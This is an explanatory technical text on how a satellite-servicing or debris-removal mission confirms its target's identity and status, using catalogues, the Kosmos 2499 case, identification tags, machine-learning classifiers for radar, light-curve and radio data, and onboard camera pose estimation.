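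A shared launch creates many more chances to misidentify a satellite. The rocket releases dozens of satellites into almost the same orbit, and for days a single measurement may fit several of them. Trackers may combine Monday's measurement of one satellite with Tuesday's measurement of another, as if both were of the same satellite. Small differences in speed gradually spread the satellites out until each has a distinct orbit. Trackers then match the orbits to the satellites' names, largely by elimination.

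Identifying satellites after a shared launch takes longer than many owners expect. Kelso's *Expert Talk* (2025) found that for five shared SpaceX launches carrying 29 to 131 passengers each, the first public orbits appeared 9 to 29 days after launch. Matching satellites to these orbits can then take a month or more, according to Kelso's *Keynote Address* (2026). By then, many of the satellites have failed because their owners could not find them in time to deal with early problems.

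### Finding and correcting a wrong identity

The quickest check uses position data from the satellite itself. Many satellites carry a navigation receiver, so the owner can calculate an orbit known to belong to that satellite. Software compares this orbit with every catalogued orbit from the launch, and the closest one is the match, provided that no other is nearly as close. Kelso says CelesTrak can do this for the imaging company Planet's satellites within minutes of the catalogue orbits appearing.

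Outsiders can do the same with navigation satellites, which broadcast their positions to everyone. *Beidou Satellites Misclassification* compared those broadcasts with the US catalogue. Every satellite matched its entry except four Chinese ones, which were two pairs, each launched together, with swapped identities.

A dead satellite can't transmit its position, but if it shares an orbit with a working twin, the twin's owner can say which of the two tracked objects it controls, and the other must be the target. Photographs can also help identify an object. SpaceNews reported in 2022 that the Australian company HEO Robotics had used cameras on other firms' satellites to photograph "Object K", which had reached orbit with nine Chinese satellites. The company concluded that the object, which the US catalogue still listed as unidentified, was probably half of the rocket's nose cone.

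Under the TraCSS specification, an owner cannot change a satellite's name or number without the catalogue's operations team. This prevents careless or dishonest edits, but leaves known errors in place while the team decides. Kelso complains that the US military often ignores identifications he has confirmed with operators. The commander of the US tracking squadron told SpaceNews that the squadron considers outside evidence but prefers data from the owner, and that some owners provide none. A servicing operator should therefore send its evidence to the catalogue's managers, get a written answer, and keep its own record of which orbit belongs to its target.

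### Kosmos 2499, the debris that manoeuvred

On 23 May 2014 a Russian rocket launched three military communications satellites. US trackers found a fourth object a few kilometres from the satellites and catalogued it as debris, with the designation 2014-028E. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Kosmos-2499*, ground observations put the object at no more than 0.3 metres, a size consistent with a fragment.

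This object raised and lowered its own orbit, which debris can't do. Observers who studied the published orbits found that it had manoeuvred between 29 and 31 May, about a week after launch. It manoeuvred again on 24 June, and in July it dropped towards the orbit of the Briz-KM, the rocket stage that had delivered it. By early August it was below the stage and gaining on it. In late October, when the planes of the two orbits nearly matched, it climbed towards the stage.

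At the end of October, after about five months, the US military corrected the object's label from debris to payload (the catalogue's word for a satellite, working or dead) and named it Kosmos 2499. The manoeuvres probably prompted the change, since there had been several and they had brought the object steadily closer to one target. Radio evidence also suggested that it was a satellite. A Russian amateur, Dmitry Pashkov, had picked up unexplained signals during the summer and eventually traced them to the object. The signals included readings of battery current and equipment temperatures.

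On 9 November the satellite passed within 760 metres of the stage, and on 25 November it came within 526 metres, moving at about six centimetres per second relative to it. Those distances are estimates from public tracking data, so they are less precise than they look. Still, the slow relative speed and the hours the satellite spent nearby leave little doubt that the approach was deliberate.

In December 2013 a similar rocket had also released a fourth object that observers took for junk, but on 5 May 2014 Russia told the United Nations that the rocket had carried four satellites. An analyst who knew this would have had reason to doubt the "debris" label on the fourth object from the launch 18 days later.

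A debris-removal mission that relied on the label that summer could have sent a servicer to a working Russian military satellite. Such cases are not limited to secret launches. In April 2026, Kelso counted 1,073 objects in the US catalogue with no type. Of these, 303 had fallen from orbit without anyone identifying them, and CelesTrak had identified 349. The other 421 were still in orbit, and he said that 339 of those were known to be active satellites. Treating "unknown" as "probably debris" would therefore have been wrong for about four out of five objects in that last group.

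### Evidence that a satellite still works

Correctly identifying a satellite does not show whether it still works. Observers on the ground can look for radio signals, manoeuvres and a controlled attitude (the direction the satellite points), and they can ask the owner. Any of these can show that part of the satellite works, but proving that no part works is much harder.

A radio signal proves that a satellite has power and a working transmitter, but not that anyone controls it. Galaxy 15 kept broadcasting during the eight and a half months in which it did not respond to commands. Its operators regained control on 23 December 2010, so a servicer that arrived that autumn to collect it because it seemed lost would have reached it shortly before it recovered.

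Radio silence is weaker evidence of a satellite's condition than a detected signal. A working satellite may transmit only over its own ground stations or only on command. Its signal may be too weak for a small antenna to pick up, or it may have switched off to recharge its batteries. The amateur radio satellite AMSAT-OSCAR 7 went silent in 1981 after its batteries failed. Amateurs heard it again in 2002, when it was running directly from its solar panels in sunlight.

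A confirmed manoeuvre is strong evidence that a satellite works, because some working system on board has to fire the thrusters. Before confirming one, the analyst must rule out a cross-tag, which can make the orbit appear to change, and a gas leak or a collision with a small object, which can actually change it.

A lack of manoeuvres is poor evidence that a satellite has stopped working, since many working satellites have no propulsion. The TraCSS specification has a separate status for satellites that are operational but cannot manoeuvre. A satellite may also manoeuvre without leaving a clear mark in public data. Kelso explains that the software used to produce the public orbits does not model manoeuvres, so a small one can look like a change in air resistance. After a large one, trackers may fail to recognise the satellite in its new orbit and list it as a new object. An active satellite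 can also go untracked. Kelso reports that the US network did not track one for 240 days up to April 2026, although its operator was sending the military a recent orbit every day.

A satellite can also go more than a year without maneuvering and still work. Observers saw no maneuvers by Kosmos 2499 from February 2015 until 25 March 2016, when it braked and began chasing its old rocket stage again.

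A satellite that keeps turning its panels towards the Sun or its antennas towards a ground station is almost certainly working. Stability alone is much weaker evidence, because gravity can keep a long satellite pointing at the Earth after its electronics have failed, and a satellite designed to spin may go on spinning. Tumbling suggests a loss of control, but the owner may still be in contact and trying to recover the satellite. Telescopes can often detect rotation from changes in brightness, but to interpret it the observer needs to know how the satellite moved when it was working.

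Only the owner knows directly whether a satellite still responds to commands, but what the owner says about it may be vague, out of date or untrue. In December 2014 the head of the Russian space agency said that Kosmos 2499 and a similar satellite had "completed their mission", but Kosmos 2499 was manoeuvring again within weeks. He may have meant only that one planned set of tests was over.

Kelso says that most operators do not share the status of their satellites, so CelesTrak infers it from orbital data. In a 2017 presentation, the US tracking squadron was still asking small-satellite operators to "Tell us when your mission is over!" (18 SPCS, 2017). The TraCSS specification accepts operational status only from the owner or operator, so an entry can remain "unknown" or go out of date. When a status is given, the exact category matters, because the owner may still need a satellite listed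 as "backup, storage or standby".

An analyst can learn more from a satellite's inactivity by first establishing what it would do if it worked. Years without a manoeuvre are not evidence of failure if the satellite never had thrusters. But a satellite that held its position in geostationary orbit for ten years and then began to drift has probably failed or been retired. The evidence is much stronger if its radio signal stopped at the same time and the owner independently gives that date for the shutdown.

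The owner can also provide better evidence than a general assurance by stating the date of last contact, the last command it tried and whether it passivated the satellite. Passivation means emptying the satellite's tanks, discharging its batteries and permanently turning off its transmitters. If the satellite failed before passivation, the owner can try to contact it once more shortly before the servicer leaves.

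### What public catalogues withhold

McDowell reports that, for certain military and intelligence satellites belonging to the United States and its allies, the US catalogue usually gives a cover name, such as USA 304, and a launch date. It leaves out the orbit and, if the satellite has come down, the date it came down. An operator therefore can't use the catalogue to check whether a spacecraft's route passes close to one of these satellites.

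Other objects are listed with an orbit but no useful name. Brian Weeden of the Secure World Foundation, who used to work on US Air Force tracking programmes, told SpaceNews that the military sometimes knows what an unidentified object is but will not disclose it. In many other cases it doesn't know. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart. The military also leaves many analyst objects out of its public data. Civil data may also be limited, since the TraCSS specification includes a field showing which countries can see a satellite's data.

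McDowell combines orbits worked out by amateur observers with other open information, and says he can usually link a secret satellite to a programme and an orbit with high confidence. An operator should search these sources, but cannot assume that amateurs have found everything.

The mission therefore needs a government to compare its plans with restricted data. The operator would submit the target, the route, the waiting orbits and the dates. Without having to reveal what they know, reviewers can answer that they have no objection, that the servicer must avoid certain dates or altitudes, or that it may not approach the object. An operator should have a second target ready, because reviewers may refuse without giving a reason.

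The government conducting this review knows its own satellites best and may have data from allies, but it can be wrong about other satellites. A response of "no objection" does not prove that the target is dead, because the reviewers may have had no information about it. The operator still needs evidence from the owner and evidence of its own.

### Tags that identify a satellite from the ground

Much of this uncertainty would disappear if each satellite carried a label readable from the ground. Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States has built one called ELROI, about the size of a thick postage stamp. *Extreme background-rejection techniques for the ELROI optical satellite license plate* (Holmes and Palmer, 2018) describes how the tag emits short flashes of laser light that encode a unique number. A small telescope with a sensor that counts individual particles of light can read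 the number. The tag has its own solar cell, so it needs no power from the satellite.

ELROI flew on two satellites launched in 2024 and identified each one before the satellite's operator knew which object it was, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *New technology will help satellites avoid collisions in space* (2025). The second launch left eight unidentified objects in orbit. Project leader David Palmer observed all eight and within 48 hours had the data to pick out the one carrying ELROI. These are the developer's own results from only two satellites, but they cover the situation where ordinary tracking is slowest.

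Ordinary LEDs may also work. DRAGRACER, a 2020 experiment by Millennium Space Systems, tested whether observers on the ground could see them on its two satellites. The satellites launched on 20 November, and the timeline in Kelly and Glad (2023), *A Summary of the DRAGRACER Flight Experiment for Orbital Debris Mitigation*, dates both the first images and the confirmed identities to 1 December. Radio tags are another option. Kelso has called for a small solar-powered device that would transmit a satellite's identity, position and speed every second.

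A tag identifies an object but does not show whether it still works. Los Alamos designed its ELROI tag to keep flashing after the host satellite fails, which would help a future removal mission. The old rocket stages and satellites that are the main targets for removal were launched before such tags were available, and the owner of a secret satellite is unlikely to fit one.

### A checklist before departure

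The ages in this checklist are suggestions. They are shortest for evidence that can change overnight, such as an orbit.

| Question | Evidence | Age at departure | Source | Who resolves a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an object in the expected orbit? | New measurements that agree with the catalogued orbit | At most 3 days | A tracking provider that does not reuse the catalogue's data | The operator's orbit analyst |
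| Does the orbit history belong to one object? | An explanation for every jump, and a check for close passes and changes of number | Complete from launch to the past week | Archived orbits and data from operators of nearby satellites | The orbit analyst and the catalogue's operations team |
| Is it the object named in the consent? | Launch record, registration, size and shape, any tag or photographs | Checked again after any change of number, name or label | The owner, the registering state and independent observers | The owner and the catalogue's operations team, in writing |
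| Has the owner finished with it? | Signed statement of last contact, last command tried and passivation | At most 30 days | The team that controlled the satellite | The licensing authority |
| Does anything suggest that it works? | Radio, orbit and brightness observations, compared with its behaviour in service | Several months of observations, ending in the past week | Observers independent of the owner | The mission director, after the owner has explained the evidence |
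| Could the target or anything near the route be sensitive? | Government review of the target, route and dates | Valid only for the plan reviewed | Officials with access to restricted data | The government, whose objection is final |

When sources conflict, the servicer stays where it is until the named person has resolved the conflict in writing. That decision should not depend on the number of sources on each side. One well-supported radio signal outweighs six catalogues that list the satellite as inactive, particularly if they all copied the same entry.

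In June 2014, object 2014-028E would have passed the first check because its position matched the catalogue. It would have failed the second because nobody could explain how debris had changed its orbit at the end of May, and the third because no owner had acknowledged a fourth object from that launch.

By December 2015 it would have been harder to tell that the same satellite still worked. It had a name, it had not visibly manoeuvred for ten months, and a senior official had said that its mission was complete. The checklist would still have required a signed statement of when the satellite's controllers last made contact with it and whether they had passivated it. A truthful statement would have stopped the approach mission, because the satellite was still working and manoeuvred again three months later.

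## Classifying objects from radar, optical and radio measurements

Ground sensors can give an operator evidence about a target that doesn't depend on what its owner says. They record far more than analysts can study object by object, so several groups have trained software to turn the measurements into labels such as "payload", "rocket body" or "manoeuvrable". Two systems from 2024 chose the accepted label more than nine times out of ten. However, the accepted labels came mostly from the public catalogue, and few studies have tested whether software can tell a working satellite from a dead one.

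### What distant sensors measure

A radar sends out pulses of radio waves and records the echoes. Analysts use the strength of an echo and the object's distance to calculate its radar cross-section, a measure in square metres of how large it appears to the radar. A satellite usually has a larger cross-section than a fragment, but the value changes as the object turns. A solar panel facing the radar can return a much stronger echo than the same panel seen edge-on.

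A telescope records the sunlight an object reflects. Astronomers give brightness in magnitudes, where a smaller number means a brighter object and a difference of five means a factor of 100 in brightness. They call a series of brightness measurements over time a light curve. If an object spins, its light curve repeats, and analysts can work out how long each turn takes.

*DebrisWatch II* (Blake, Cooke and colleagues, 2026) reports that satellites and rocket stages near geostationary orbit cluster around magnitude 12, while many uncatalogued objects there are fainter than magnitude 15, which makes them at least 16 times dimmer. But brightness also depends on the angles between the Sun, the object and the telescope, so a single reading is a poor guide to size. Small fragments are the hardest to study because many tumble fast and repeatedly fade into the background noise.

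Radio receivers detect a satellite's own transmissions and measure their frequency and polarisation (the direction in which the waves vibrate). Repeated tracking adds a history of the orbit, which analysts can search for manoeuvres.

To build a classifier, researchers reduce these records to a set of numbers, called features, for each object. They give the classifier the features and correct labels of thousands of objects, and it finds combinations of features that separate one label from another. It can then label new objects, but only with the labels it was trained on, so a classifier trained only on payloads, debris and rocket bodies will put anything else into one of those three groups.

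### How LeoLabs sorts objects by type and manoeuvrability

The company LeoLabs tracks objects in low orbit with its own network of ten radars. *Multi-Layered Machine Learning for Rapid LEO Object Characterization leveraging Global Radar Data* (She, Phelps and colleagues, 2024) describes the company's software, which first classifies each object by type and estimates its size, then checks whether each payload has manoeuvred.

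To determine an object's type, the software uses the radar cross-section, how clearly each echo stands out from the noise, and how many measurements the radar gets during a pass. A larger object usually stays detectable for longer, so the radar gets more measurements of it. The software collects a year of these measurements and summarises each kind with figures such as the minimum, median, several percentiles and maximum. The extremes are useful because a satellite with big panels occasionally returns a very strong echo.

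She and her colleagues used boosted decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the median cross-section exceeds one square metre, and then gives each label a score. Boosting adds small trees one at a time, choosing each to reduce the errors of the earlier ones. The classifier outputs the label with the highest total score.

The manoeuvre check compares an object's orbit with a model's prediction of how air resistance should lower it. The software flags changes too large for air resistance to explain, then calculates how often they happened, how fast the altitude changed and how much the speed changed.

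Drag is another clue. LeoLabs estimates it when calculating an object's orbit. A satellite that raises its own orbit can appear to have negative drag, as if the air were pushing it forward. She and colleagues found only small positive values for Envisat, the dead European satellite, and many negative ones for a manoeuvring OneWeb communications satellite.

Finally, the software places all the objects on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together. Newly launched Starlink satellites form a cluster on the map within days, so an analyst could notice one object in a batch that looks or behaves differently. The map cannot be scored for accuracy because there is no agreed correct position for each object.

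To score the labels, the researchers divided the catalogued objects into five groups, trained the software on four and tested it on the fifth, then rotated the groups until each had been the test. They repeated this process ten times. Mean accuracy was 90.7% for object type and 91.7% for manoeuvrability.

The paper also gives a confusion matrix, a table that compares true labels with the software's labels, from a single sample test of object type. Each row adds up to 100%.

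| True type | Labelled payload | Labelled debris | Labelled rocket body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Debris | 4% | 95% | 1% |
| Rocket body | 33% | 3% | 64% |

In a similar sample for manoeuvrability, the software labelled 9% of manoeuvrable payloads non-manoeuvrable and 7% of non-manoeuvrable payloads manoeuvrable.

### Why 91% accuracy does not reveal the mistakes that matter

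Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but the mistakes in this table have different consequences. If a removal mission relied on the labels, the 10% of payloads that the software called debris or rocket bodies could lead it to a working satellite. The 33% of rocket bodies that it called payloads would mostly make the mission miss some good targets. Another classifier could mislabel twice as many payloads but fewer rocket bodies and have the same overall accuracy.

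Rare types also have little effect on the average. Weighting the three types equally would lower the sample's average to 83%, because the software recognised only 64% of rocket bodies. She and colleagues say that many of the misclassified rocket bodies resemble non-manoeuvrable payloads in most features. They accepted this weakness because their main aim was to find payloads.

The table shows how many payloads are labelled "debris", but a planner also needs to know how likely an object labelled "debris" is to be a payload. That likelihood depends on the base rate of payloads, which a later section works through.

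The order of the steps creates another risk. According to the paper, the manoeuvre check covers only payloads already in the catalogue and unknown objects that the software has labelled payloads. A satellite therefore misses the check if the software labels it debris or the catalogue already lists it as debris. In June 2014 the catalogue still listed Kosmos 2499 as debris, so a system following these steps would have skipped the check that could have shown it was not.

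A satellite labelled "non-manoeuvrable" may also still be working. The analysts who labelled the training data judged only whether a satellite had manoeuvred during the period they examined, and even a full year of data would have missed that Kosmos 2499 still worked. Conversely, a dead satellite can be classed as manoeuvrable, because one that failed last month will still have manoeuvres in its year-long record for most of the coming year.

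Two details of the test make its results harder to apply to an unusual target. More than 6,000 Starlink satellites were in orbit, but She and colleagues included only 500 in the manoeuvrability test so that they would not dominate it. They mention no such limit for object type, so the 90% result for payloads may largely reflect how well the software recognises Starlinks. LeoLabs says it can label an object within 72 hours of linking radar data to it, but the paper gives no separate accuracy for objects with only a few days of data.

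### How the Applied Physics Laboratory identifies a particular satellite

LeoLabs' software can classify an object as a payload, but an operator also needs to know which payload it is. Trackers usually identify a satellite from its orbit alone, which becomes unreliable when satellites make large manoeuvres or come close to each other. *Multi-Phenomenology Fusion for Satellite Identification* (Putman, McComas and Faustman, 2024) reports tests of a program from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory that also uses each satellite's past measurements. The paper gives the example of Shijian-21, a Chinese spacecraft that docked with a dead navigation satellite and towed it to an orbit about 300 km above the geostationary belt.

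The program works in four steps:

1. It calculates the smallest change in speed that each catalogued object would have needed to reach the unidentified object's orbit, and drops every candidate above a limit that the user sets.
2. It looks up how often each remaining candidate has produced particular values of brightness, radar cross-section, radio frequency and polarisation.
3. For each candidate, it takes the probability of each new measurement and multiplies these probabilities together.
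4. It scales the results so that they add up to one, and reports the highest as its answer and its confidence.

In an invented example, only satellites A and B could have reached the orbit. The new brightness reading has a probability of 0.3 if the object is A and 0.1 if it is B. The corresponding probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1 for the radar reading, and 0.5 and 0.05 for the radio frequency. Multiplying them gives 0.03 for A and 0.0005 for B. After scaling these results to add up to 1, the program calculates a 98% probability that the object is A.

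That 98% assumes the object is A or B. If it is a secret satellite missing from the catalogue, or one excluded because the limit on speed changes was too low, the program will still divide all the probability between A and B. Multiplication also treats every reading as separate evidence. Ten brightness readings from the same minute provide little more evidence than one, but the program can count them as ten separate pieces of evidence and produce a probability that is too high.

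Putman and colleagues replayed 666 real manoeuvres and close approaches, giving the program measurements in the order they had arrived. In 632 scenarios (95%), the program reached the correct identity and kept it. An earlier version, which sorted past measurements into coarse bins instead of using smoother curves, did so in only 597.

### When to trust the stated confidence

A program is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Putman and colleagues found that confidence matched accuracy least well in the middle of the range, but when confidence was above 90%, the program was right about 99% of the time.

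Putman and colleagues therefore suggest trusting answers above 90%. Below that, the program could abstain, giving no label and either passing the case to a person or waiting for more measurements. A mission could use the same rule but should first test the threshold on new cases, because they proposed it after seeing how the program had done on these 666 scenarios. The 99% refers to individual answers, and the program gave a new one after every measurement, so scenarios with more measurements contributed more answers.

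All but one of the failures involved very little data. With only the brightness reading from the example above, the program would give A 75% and B 25%, and one unusual flash of sunlight could make it rank the wrong satellite first. More readings of different kinds usually reduce the effect of such a flash. Having little past data on a candidate also causes problems, because the program then gives it a generic range of values centred on the median for all objects.

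The sensors in this test were following their own schedules, and nobody had pointed them at these satellites for the test. An operator preparing a mission can do better by paying for observations of its target over several weeks with more than one kind of sensor.

When the target is dead, however, the program may lack its most useful measurement, because most dead satellites don't transmit. Putman and colleagues removed one kind of data at a time and found that results got worse in 80% of scenarios without radio frequency, 75% without radar cross-section, and 28% without brightness. Scenarios chosen for manoeuvres or close approaches also tend to involve working satellites. The 95% figure may therefore be too optimistic for old debris, particularly near similar objects, where Putman and colleagues say the program struggles.

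### Neither test can reveal an error in the catalogue's labels

She and colleagues took every object type from Space-Track, the US military's public catalogue site. Putman and colleagues treated the identity that Space-Track published after each manoeuvre or approach as the correct one. This scoring would reward a program for repeating any Space-Track mistake and penalise it for giving the right answer instead. For example, an answer of "payload" for Kosmos 2499 in June 2014 would have counted as an error.

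The 99% therefore measures agreement with Space-Track, which is close to accuracy for most objects because most labels are right. But the catalogue is most likely to be wrong about the objects a servicer most needs to identify correctly, such as similar satellites from one launch and satellites whose owners hide them.

LeoLabs' manoeuvrability labels are more independent, because they combine information from satellite operators with its own analysts' judgement. But the analysts worked from orbital histories, as the software does. If a cross-tag made an orbit appear to jump, both the analysts and the software could mistake the jump for a manoeuvre.

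Putman and colleagues warn about a related way of counting evidence twice. Some tracking software uses brightness to match measurements to satellites. If the identity program then uses the same brightness data to identify the satellite, it will tend to confirm the original match. An operator who asks a tracking company for independent confirmation should check that the company has not already used the brightness data to make the match.

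*Detecting Satellites in Radio-Frequency Data via Semi-Supervised Learning* (Trotter, Eren and colleagues, 2026) used three hours of data from ALTAIR, a large radar in the Pacific. Software sorted the echoes into 25 patterns, and experts marked the ones that looked like Starlinks. The researchers trained a classifier on the first 80% of the recording and tested it on the rest. It agreed perfectly with the experts' Starlink labels but found only 9 of the 15 Starlinks expected from catalogued orbits.

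In the training data, the patterns had matched 44 of 57 Starlinks, so some of the misses came from the patterns. Some satellites may also have passed too far from the centre of the beam to return a clear echo. The test included only 15 satellites, so the 60% is a rough figure. Even so, reporting only the agreement with the experts would have hidden the problem.

Researchers can avoid doubtful labels by simulating the objects. Ling and Yang (2025), in *Supervised Classification of LEO Debris Families Using Multi-Set Proper Elements*, simulated explosions of 232 Starlink satellites and followed the fragments for 60 days. They trained neural networks to predict from the orbits whether two fragments came from the same satellite. The best network scored 0.858, meaning it would rank a random matching pair above a random non-matching pair about 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

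Ling and Yang simulated every fragment, so they knew where each came from. But they simulated only explosions of one family of satellites, so results could be worse for real debris from old rocket stages. For a servicing mission, the best test would use real satellites identified by their owners or by tags like ELROI.

### Newer work with light curves

Kyselica, Hrobár and colleagues (2025), in *LCDC*, built a public test in which software must recognise six types of rocket stage from their light curves. They trained five neural networks on 5,676 samples and tested them on 1,404 others. The best network was right 72.5% of the time, compared with 39% for always guessing the most common type, the Chinese CZ-3B stage.

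One older method recognised 85% of light curves from Delta 4 stages in its original study, but only 9% when Kyselica and colleagues trained it on their own data. They note that the comparison is not entirely fair, because the original study had 500 samples of each type, while theirs had only 233 Delta 4 samples for training. Still, a planner should not expect a published error rate to hold for a different mix of objects.

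Even the 72.5% may be too high for stages that were not in the training data. Kyselica and colleagues kept samples from each continuous observation together, but let different observations of the same stage appear in both training and testing. A network could therefore do well by memorising how particular stages flash. Fourteen stages supplied more than 60% of the CZ-3B observations. The researchers considered splitting the data by object, but some types had too few objects.

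The test suits an operator who wants to recognise objects it already observes regularly. An operator facing an unfamiliar object would need a test that trains the classifier on some rocket stages and tests it on others. Every object in this test was a rocket stage, so the test did not measure how often a satellite would be mistaken for one.

Light curves also go out of date because the spin rates of dead objects change. Kyselica and colleagues followed a Delta 4 stage that took 273 seconds to turn in December 2015 and about 180 seconds in September 2023. *Brightness, Colour, Polarisation* (2026) reports that the dead geostationary satellite Gorizont-6 instead slowed over nine months. In both cases the researchers think sunlight pushing on the object was probably responsible. An operator should therefore use recent light curves, both to identify a target and to plan a capture.

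Large groups of identical satellites make it easier to notice when one behaves strangely. *Brightness Characteristics of the Qianfan Satellites and Evidence That Some Are Tumbling* (2025) analyzed 1,161 brightness measurements of satellites in a new Chinese communications network, including 98 of satellites that were tumbling or had otherwise failed. An observer can compare a suspect Qianfan satellite with identical working ones, but can't do this for an old satellite that was the only one of its kind.

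### Newer work with radio signals and orbit changes

Radio telescopes can also identify satellites. Grigg, Tingay and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced detection and identification of satellites using an all-sky multi-frequency survey*, used two prototype stations for a large telescope in Western Australia and identified 152 satellites in 1.6 million all-sky images taken over almost 20 days. They used simulations to estimate a misidentification rate below 1%, much lower than the error rates of the classifiers above, but did not check it with the satellites' owners.

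Several of the satellites that Grigg and colleagues detected had been decommissioned and, like AMSAT-OSCAR 7, were probably transmitting whenever sunlight reached their solar panels. Other signals did not come from antennas, because a satellite's equipment can also leak radio noise. A telescope may also pick up an FM broadcast from Earth reflected off a satellite, whether or not the satellite still works.

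Orbit histories can help identify a satellite's type of propulsion as well as whether it has manoeuvred. *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (2025) describes a competition to recognise the behaviour of satellites in geostationary orbit. Entrants worked with 2,402 orbit histories, some of them simulated. Each history covered six months and gave the satellite's position every two hours. Experts had marked when each satellite's behaviour changed and what kind of propulsion it used after each change.

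Such software could save an analyst a lot of searching by finding the date a satellite stopped holding its position. It could not determine the reason, so the operator would still have to ask the satellite's owner.

### Direct tests of working against dead satellites

A removal mission has to establish whether an object is active, and two papers from the same Italian group come closest to addressing this. In *A Neural Network analysis of single-channel Light Curves*, Bencivenga, Anton Matacera and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of neural network to sort objects into active and inactive, using real light curves from open databases. In *Neural Network Analysis of Multi-Channel Light Curves*, Bencivenga, Matacera and colleagues (2025) continued with light curves with more than one channel of data. Kyselica and colleagues cite an earlier study by Agathanggelou and others (2022) that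 used the categories active, inactive and decayed.

The later Italian paper stresses that inactive objects greatly outnumber active ones in real use. This imbalance can make a useless classifier look accurate. If 950 of 1,000 objects are inactive, a classifier that labels everything inactive is 95% accurate but misses all 50 active satellites. Before relying on a classifier, a mission planner should ask what share of active satellites it labeled inactive, who decided which were active, and whether the same satellites appeared in both training and testing.

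Light curves are also physically limited to showing mainly how an object is turning, so satellites that spin by design or that gravity keeps steady can mislead both programs and human observers.

The other studies in this section examine an object's type, identity, origin or behaviour. This information can help an analyst, but it does not establish whether the object is a working satellite.

An operator can still use these programs safely if their results can only make the mission more cautious. If any of them labels the target active, manoeuvrable or unlike the object named in the consent, the mission should wait until a person has explained the result. A label of "inactive" should not replace the owner's signed statement or shorten the months of observation that the departure checklist requires.

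## Recognising the target with onboard cameras

Once a servicer is near its target, its own camera can record details that telescopes on the ground rarely can, and it records more as the distance shrinks. With a hypothetical camera that spreads a 20-degree view across 2,000 pixels, a target three metres wide would be smaller than one pixel beyond about 17 km. It would be 17 pixels wide at 1 km and about 100 pixels wide at 170 metres. A longer lens would show more detail but cover less sky, so the servicer could more easily lose a target whose position was uncertain.

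### A point of light among the stars

From far away, the target looks like a star, but it moves against the real ones. Software matches the stars to a star map to work out where the camera is pointing, then calculates the direction to the moving point. Stanford University (2024) compares this to a sailor's use of a sextant. In the StarFOX experiment it describes, satellites flying as a group located one another by camera. One satellite took a picture every minute, and software sorted the points of light into other members of the group, stars and clutter, according to Stanford's Space Rendezvous Lab. The estimated orbits became more accurate as measurements accumulated.

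An object's direction alone doesn't show how far away it is, so a slow object nearby and a faster one further away can follow almost the same path across the picture. The servicer can reduce this uncertainty by firing its thrusters, because the resulting change in its position shifts a near object in the picture more than a distant one.

If the point follows the predicted path, something is in the expected orbit, but it may not be the target, because the prediction came from the catalogue. If a cross-tag has swapped the target with a neighbour, the servicer will find the neighbour where the catalogue puts the target. Brightness can rule out some objects. A point 100 times fainter than expected is probably not a nine-tonne rocket stage, but a point of the expected brightness could be any object of about that size. The operator should also look for a second point near the path, since another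 candidate is easiest to notice while both objects are in the picture.

### A shape of uncertain size

As the servicer closes in, the target grows from a point to a shape in the camera images. A detector, a neural network trained to find a spacecraft in an image and draw a box around it, can then track the target. A person can usually tell a cylindrical rocket stage from a satellite with solar panels, which guards against approaching the wrong type of object, but two satellites built on the same standard body may look identical.

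Size can help identify an object, but software can't measure it from a single picture. An object two metres wide and 200 metres away looks as wide in the picture as one three metres wide and 300 metres away. If the software mistakes the smaller object for the three-metre target, it will calculate a distance of 300 metres, and the servicer will be 100 metres closer than its operators believe.

A laser rangefinder would measure the true 200 metres and reveal the mismatch. Operators should treat such a mismatch as a sign that the object may be the wrong one, not only as a navigation fault. But laser instruments are heavy and use a lot of power for a small servicer. Church and Nikolian (2026), in *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation*, report that the one used for the first Mission Extension Vehicle's docking has a mass of 12.4 to 15.3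 kg and normally uses about 71 watts.

### How software estimates orientation

Engineers call an object's position and orientation relative to the camera its pose. Many of the most accurate programs estimate it in three steps:

1. A detector finds the spacecraft, and the program crops the picture around it.
2. A neural network marks chosen points on the spacecraft, such as the corners of its body and the tips of its antennas.
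3. A solver looks up where those points are on a 3D model of the spacecraft. It then finds the pose at which a camera would see them where the network marked them.

A series of poses also gives the target's spin. If the target turns 30 degrees in a minute about a steady axis, it takes 12 minutes to make one full turn.

This method assumes which spacecraft is in the picture. If the picture shows another satellite with a similar box-shaped body, the network can still mark its points and the solver can still return a pose. The marked points may then fit the model badly, which would be a warning, but a good fit doesn't prove that the object is the target. Hadfield, Degirmenci and Tremblay (2026) warn in *DOPER*, a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, that a close fit can hide a wrong orientation when an object is symmetrical. For the same reason, a close fit can hide a wrong object of similar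 shape.

Some newer software doesn't require prior knowledge of the object. *Monocular Navigation Relative to Unknown Spacecraft Using a Transformer-Aided Kalman Filter* (2026) describes a network that estimates how an unfamiliar spacecraft has moved and turned between pictures. A filter, a program that combines measurements with a model of the objects' motion, then calculates the pose, including the distance. The researchers trained and tested the method on synthetic images of 103 spacecraft. An operator could use such a program to navigate while the object's identity is still in question, but an accurate pose would not show whether the object is the right one.

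### Why training on synthetic images fails in real light

Training a network takes thousands of pictures with known poses, and nobody has that many photographs of a particular dead satellite. Engineers therefore generate pictures from a computer model of it. But orbit has no air to scatter sunlight, so in real photographs shadows can be completely black while sunlit metal turns solid white. A network trained to find the edge of a panel in clean synthetic images may find the edge of a shadow instead.

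The computer model may also be wrong. Hadfield and colleagues point out that rendering a model from more angles can't restore a part the model leaves out. Old targets may not have a good model. Banker, Wozniak and colleagues (2026), in *Current state of the multi-agent multi-view experimental and digital twin rendezvous (MMEDR-Autonomous)*, note that a 3D model is often unavailable before flight.

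Stanford and the European Space Agency created the SPEED+ dataset to measure how much accuracy networks lose when they move from synthetic to real images. It has about 60,000 synthetic images of the Tango satellite and 9,531 laboratory photographs of a mock-up. Soft "lightbox" lighting imitates sunlight reflected from the Earth in 6,740 of the photographs, and a harsh "sunlamp" imitates direct sunlight in the other 2,791.

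Lighting affects even the first step, detecting the target. In *Domain Adaptive Object Detection for Space Applications with Real-Time Constraints* (2025), a detector trained only on synthetic images scored 44.4 out of 100 on sunlamp photographs. With 500 labelled photographs to learn from, it scored 63.4.

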